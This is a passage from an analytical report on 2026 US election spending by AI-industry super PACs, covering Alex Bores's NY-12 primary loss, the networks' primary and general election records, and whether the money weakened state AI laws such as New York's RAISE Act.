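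The Tech Oversight Project's main statements about Bores came before most of this money. In November 2025 it described the race as the public interest against "Big Tech billionaires". A month later, after Hochul signed the RAISE Act, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) celebrated a victory over "big-money opposition from Big Tech super PACs", although she had signed the bill on the condition that lawmakers weaken it. By June 2026 that description of the race was incomplete, because a billionaire and an AI company's allies were also backing Bores. The watchdog does not appear to have commented on the primary result.

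### How much each side spent

Published totals agree on the spending against Bores but differ by about $6 million on the spending for him. *Micah takes Manhattan* (City & State, 2026), which cites Politico's count, and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) both count spending by groups outside the Public First network. Sledge counted only the two main networks and gave a combined total of $21.3 million. Subtracting the $8 million spent against Bores leaves about $13 million for him.

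| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups counted on Bores's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | About $8 million | About $13 million | Public First network |
| City & State | About $8 million | About $18 million | Anthropic-linked super PACs and Larsen's |
| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | All super PACs favouring AI safety rules |

Larsen's $3.5 million pledge would account for more than half of the difference. The rest may have come from smaller groups or from Larsen spending more than the pledge. By any of these counts, Bores's AI-related supporters outspent Leading the Future by at least $5 million.

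The race also drew outside money from sources other than AI. Outside groups of all kinds had spent more than $40 million on it by the time of the vote, Gizmodo reported. More than $26 million of that went to advertising, making the race the second most expensive House primary for ads in recent history.

### Why Bores lost

Micah Lasher, an Assembly member from the Upper West Side, won with 39.04 percent of the vote to Bores's 35.01 percent, according to the unofficial count in PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Schlossberg came third with 10.79 percent.

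One explanation is that the attack worked. City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners, and an opinion article in Common Dreams warned that the network's approach "may be working". The margin was only four points, so the ads would have decided the race if they had moved about one voter in fifty from Bores to Lasher. An accusation of helping ICE could plausibly do that in this district. But no poll or study has measured the effect of the ads, and Bores's supporters had more money to answer them. Leading the Future did not claim credit; when Axios asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

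Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argues that the attack backfired. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

Part of that argument is well supported. The attack made Bores nationally known, and both Carson's network and Larsen got involved in the race in response to Leading the Future. AI-related groups on the other side spent at least $1.60 for every dollar the super PAC spent against Bores.

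The polling comparison is weaker evidence. Bores had been in the race for only a few weeks when the network named him, and a state legislator could expect to gain support over the next seven months anyway, even in a field that grew to nearly a dozen candidates. His campaign said it raised $1.2 million on its first day in October, and Axios put its total for all of 2025 at $2.2 million, so more than half of that year's money came in before Leading the Future's attack drew attention to him. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, a report from National Public Radio, concluded that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores's chances of winning.

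Lasher also had advantages that had nothing to do with AI:

- Nadler, for whom he had once worked, endorsed him, as did Governor Hochul and many of the district's influential Democratic clubs. Bores had the support of Carolyn Maloney, a former member of Congress who lost to Nadler in 2022, according to Fortune (2026).
- Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York and another of Lasher's former employers, spent $10 million supporting him. That was more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.
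- The candidates' views on Israel were a central issue in the country's most heavily Jewish congressional district, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

AI may not have mattered much to voters. Rogelberg reported that when Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 Americans about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance. That survey was national, and voters in NY-12 had heard far more about AI than most. But even voters who cared about AI had little reason to prefer Bores on the issue, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres. Carson told Newsday before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that Public First would "win either way".

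Lasher's endorsements and Bloomberg's money are enough to explain a four-point win, and Rogelberg noted that observers had expected Lasher to beat Bores. The Palantir ads could still have made the difference in a race this close, but so could several other things, and the available evidence isn't enough to separate their effects.

Leading the Future gained little on policy, whether or not its ads affected the vote. Bores, the RAISE Act's best-known sponsor, lost, but the nomination went to another of the law's sponsors, who promised to pursue much the same agenda. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said Public First did not get what it wanted either. He told Rogelberg that its backers had hoped to say they elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

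In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of "the two big AI companies". Bores has continued to campaign on AI. In September, he told Gioino that the political debate over AI was still wide open, and urged Democrats to agree on a common position (Gioino 2026, *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*).

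## Did the super PAC's money win elsewhere, and did it weaken AI rules?

The Tech Oversight Project fears that the industry's money will buy a compliant Congress that will replace state AI laws with weak federal ones. The Bores race alone cannot show whether that fear is justified, because Leading the Future had also backed 28 candidates by the end of June 2026, mostly in places where AI was hardly an issue.

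### The letter to five Democrats

On 15 April 2026, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 13 other groups, including Common Cause and Friends of the Earth, wrote to five House Democrats whom the network had endorsed: Yvette Clarke of New York, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Jimmy Gomez and Sam Liccardo of California, and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The groups asked them to disavow the network because Trump's allies "atop OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz" had given it over $50 million, and because preemption would remove state protections for children and consumers.

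If anything, the sum was too low, since Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans had given about $75 million by then. But the letter did not discuss how the five members had voted on AI or what they had said about it. One of the five, Gottheimer, also got a friendly ad from the rival Public First Action. The groups were also asking for a symbolic gesture, because a candidate can denounce a super PAC's ads but cannot stop them.

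None of the five appears to have disavowed the network. In May, the network endorsed three more House Democrats: Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. Vlasto told Axios that the group was "proud to support these leaders" and wanted a broad coalition that put "the politics and extremes aside".

Hoyle came closest to disavowing the super PAC, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*. She had called an earlier attempt at preemption "outrageous" and a "Big Tech backroom deal". When Transformer first asked about the endorsement, she said AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people", and her spokesman said she had not sought the network's support. Shortly after Transformer asked Leading the Future for comment, Hoyle's office sent a new statement, which it revised several times. In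 the last version, her office said the network had endorsed her because it was building "a broader coalition around AI regulation".

Hoyle's spokesman also said there was no money to reject, although Think Big had already reported spending $292,419 on ads for her. The timing suggests that she did not want to offend the network, but nobody has shown that the network contacted her. She called for federal rules that protect workers and consumers, but did not say that they should override state laws.

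### Primaries outside New York

The network won nearly all its primaries because it mostly chose candidates who were likely to win anyway. Of the 28 candidates the network had backed by the end of June, CNBC counted 25 winners and two still waiting for their elections. The only loser was Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, for whom the network had bought $1.43 million of advertising. Public First, a network with opposing aims, also mostly chose likely winners, and it won every race it entered except Bores's.

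Two Texas primaries show the difference between helping a candidate win and backing one who is already ahead. Chris Gober, an Austin lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC, ran in the Republican primary for the seat of retiring Representative Michael McCaul. American Mission had spent about $747,000 on the race by late February, according to The Texas Tribune. That was nearly half of the advertising money spent on Gober's behalf. In an open race with many little-known candidates, that much advertising could well have decided the nomination.

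Tom Sell won 40 percent of the first-round vote in a Republican primary around Lubbock, more than double the share of any rival. American Mission stayed out of that round but spent about $579,000 in the opening weeks of the runoff. CNBC lists Jackson as the network's only loss, so Sell must have won the runoff. His win counts as much as Gober's in the network's record, though he would probably have won without the money.

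Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed newsletter, has measured how much backing favourites can inflate a super PAC's win rate. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that the crypto industry's Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake's spokesman could still advertise a success rate of about 92 percent.

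Spending on safe seats can still make sense. Matt Sledge, who tracked the spending for The Intercept, suggested in *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the goal may be "a few friends in Congress", since a few members can sometimes stop a bill. The network's win rate cannot show whether it has gained such friends. Votes on AI bills might, but most of the new members it backed have not cast any yet.

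### The general election

Leading the Future spent much less in the autumn, although, according to Bot Mutiny, its network still had $34 million at its last report before the vote. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put the remainder after the election at just over $20 million.

News organisations and researchers counted the results in several ways:

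| Tally | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Intercept, 29 October | Direct spending by AI super PACs on both sides | 5 percent went to contested general election races |
| Fortune, 4 November | Republicans in the closest races with backing from either side's AI super PACs | Most lost |
| WIRED, after the election | Leading the Future's general election spending | About $10 million, mostly in safe seats |
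| White's tracker | All AI super PAC spending in the 2026 cycle | $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats |
| White, 4 November | Crypto and AI money together, in the 12 competitive races called by then | The industries' side lost nine |

The Intercept's 5 percent figure must be a share of everything the groups spent in 2026, including $50.7 million in the primaries, not just of their general election spending. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, 31 percent of that went to competitive races. All of the money for competitive races supported one candidate, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina.

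Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had pulled back because they realised how much the public disliked data centres and worried about losing jobs. That is plausible, but the groups have not confirmed it. A group also has little reason to spend on close races in November if it cares more about having reliable allies than about which party is in power.

Fortune's tally, which Stan reports, reflects the Republicans' losses across the country more than Leading the Future's influence. It includes Republicans whom Public First supported because they wanted stronger AI rules. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their ads. The result still hurt the industry, which had spent more on the losing party. Rouhandeh (2026) found in *These are the candidates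 attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists nine defeats in 12 races for the two industries. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those nine races, including more than $64 million in crypto money on the Ohio Senate race that returned Sherrod Brown to Congress. The AI money listed for these defeats totals only about $7 million, of which about $3 million came from Public First and Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group. Of the nine races, Leading the Future lost only Graham's.

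The network also lost in North Carolina, where it had spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican House primary. Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC to which some OpenAI employees had promised money, then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost the general election to the Democrat, Don Davis. On the morning after the election, the results were still unclear for Jimmy Gomez, one of the five Democrats who received the April letter, and for Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom American Mission had supported with $590,428.

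### Darline Graham's defeat

Trump had hand-picked Darline Graham to fill the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her. White counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money, and Rouhandeh counted $4.5 million from pro-AI groups. By any of these figures, the network spent more on this race than on any other in the general election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the seat.

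Graham ran about 10 points behind the Republican candidate for governor (Gioino, 2026, *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night*), so a poor national result for Republicans cannot fully explain her loss. Voters may have objected to data centres, to the way she got the seat or to her as a candidate. She lost despite the super PAC's money, but there is no good evidence that the money caused her loss.

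### What the network and Sam Altman said

Leading the Future has said it aims to build a group of allies over time. *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* (Pack and Steinhauser, 2026) reported in April that the group had promised $1.5 million to three more Republican candidates, including Flint, after its early primary wins. In the summer its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* that it would "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, a new member in a safe seat is a success, and Graham's defeat was one expensive failure. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Public First is a rival, and Republicans it had supported also lost.

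Stan reported that in early October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treated this as an admission of failure. Altman is not a donor to the network and was speaking a month before the general election, so his remark is not evidence of what happened in November. It also came within days of the news that the Brockmans would not give their second $25 million. By then the super PAC had become an embarrassment to OpenAI, which gave Altman a reason to distance the company from it.

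### What happened to the rules

Congress has not passed preemption, the network's main goal. CNBC reported in July 2026 that Republicans had tried and failed several times, and that any AI law was unlikely that year because so few working days remained. The same deadlock has blocked the federal safety law that many of the network's critics want. Members of this Congress had introduced hundreds of AI bills by the spring, according to The Texas Tribune, and none had made progress.

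The White House has pushed to preempt state AI laws but has not succeeded. After Trump's executive order of December 2025, the administration sent Congress a framework that urged it to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Build American AI supported the framework, but it is only a request, and state laws stay in force unless Congress or a court acts. New York still completed the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois passed its own AI safety bill that spring. Other states may have held back because of the order, but that would be much harder to detect.

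The election probably made it harder to pass a federal law that overrides state AI rules. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune in the spring that the effect of the AI money would depend on which party controlled the House and which committees the new members joined. Democrats now control the House, and many of them recently backed a children's online safety bill that would set minimum federal privacy standards and let states go further, according to CNBC. Leading the Future wants a national AI law that would prevent states from adding stricter rules.

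About a month after the network announced its campaign against Bores, Governor Hochul made New York state lawmakers drop the RAISE Act's ban on releasing dangerous models. This was the clearest weakening of an AI rule since the network's launch, but the timing alone does not show that the super PAC influenced her. Her stated objection was that the bill was too vague.

### Fear of the money

A super PAC can also affect laws without winning elections if legislators avoid certain bills for fear of becoming its next target. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to the industry and "may be afraid of making them angry". Roberts was more sceptical, arguing that the AI groups mostly pay to elect "kindred spirits" and do not try to change anyone's mind.

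Hoyle's change of tone is the best public evidence for Vandewalker's view, but it is only one case. Deterrence is hard to study because a legislator who drops a bill may leave no record of the reason. If deterrence were widespread, Congress should have become more timid about AI in 2026, but it seems to have become bolder. Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC in July that members were introducing more AI bills because of concern about powerful new models. Sledge noticed that general election candidates were competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety.

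Voters also elected some of the people the industry had most reason to fear. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, wants a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Manny Rutinel, who sponsored what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill, unseated a Republican in Colorado with help from Public First and Chris Larsen's super PAC.

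The network's support may even have become a liability. The polling firm Data for Progress surveyed over 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, and about three-quarters said that learning an AI super PAC had helped a candidate would put them off that candidate, according to Bot Mutiny. But Guardrails Alliance paid for the poll, and most voters never learn who funds an ad. Curi noted that the ads from both networks largely avoided the subject of AI, which made the connection even harder to see.
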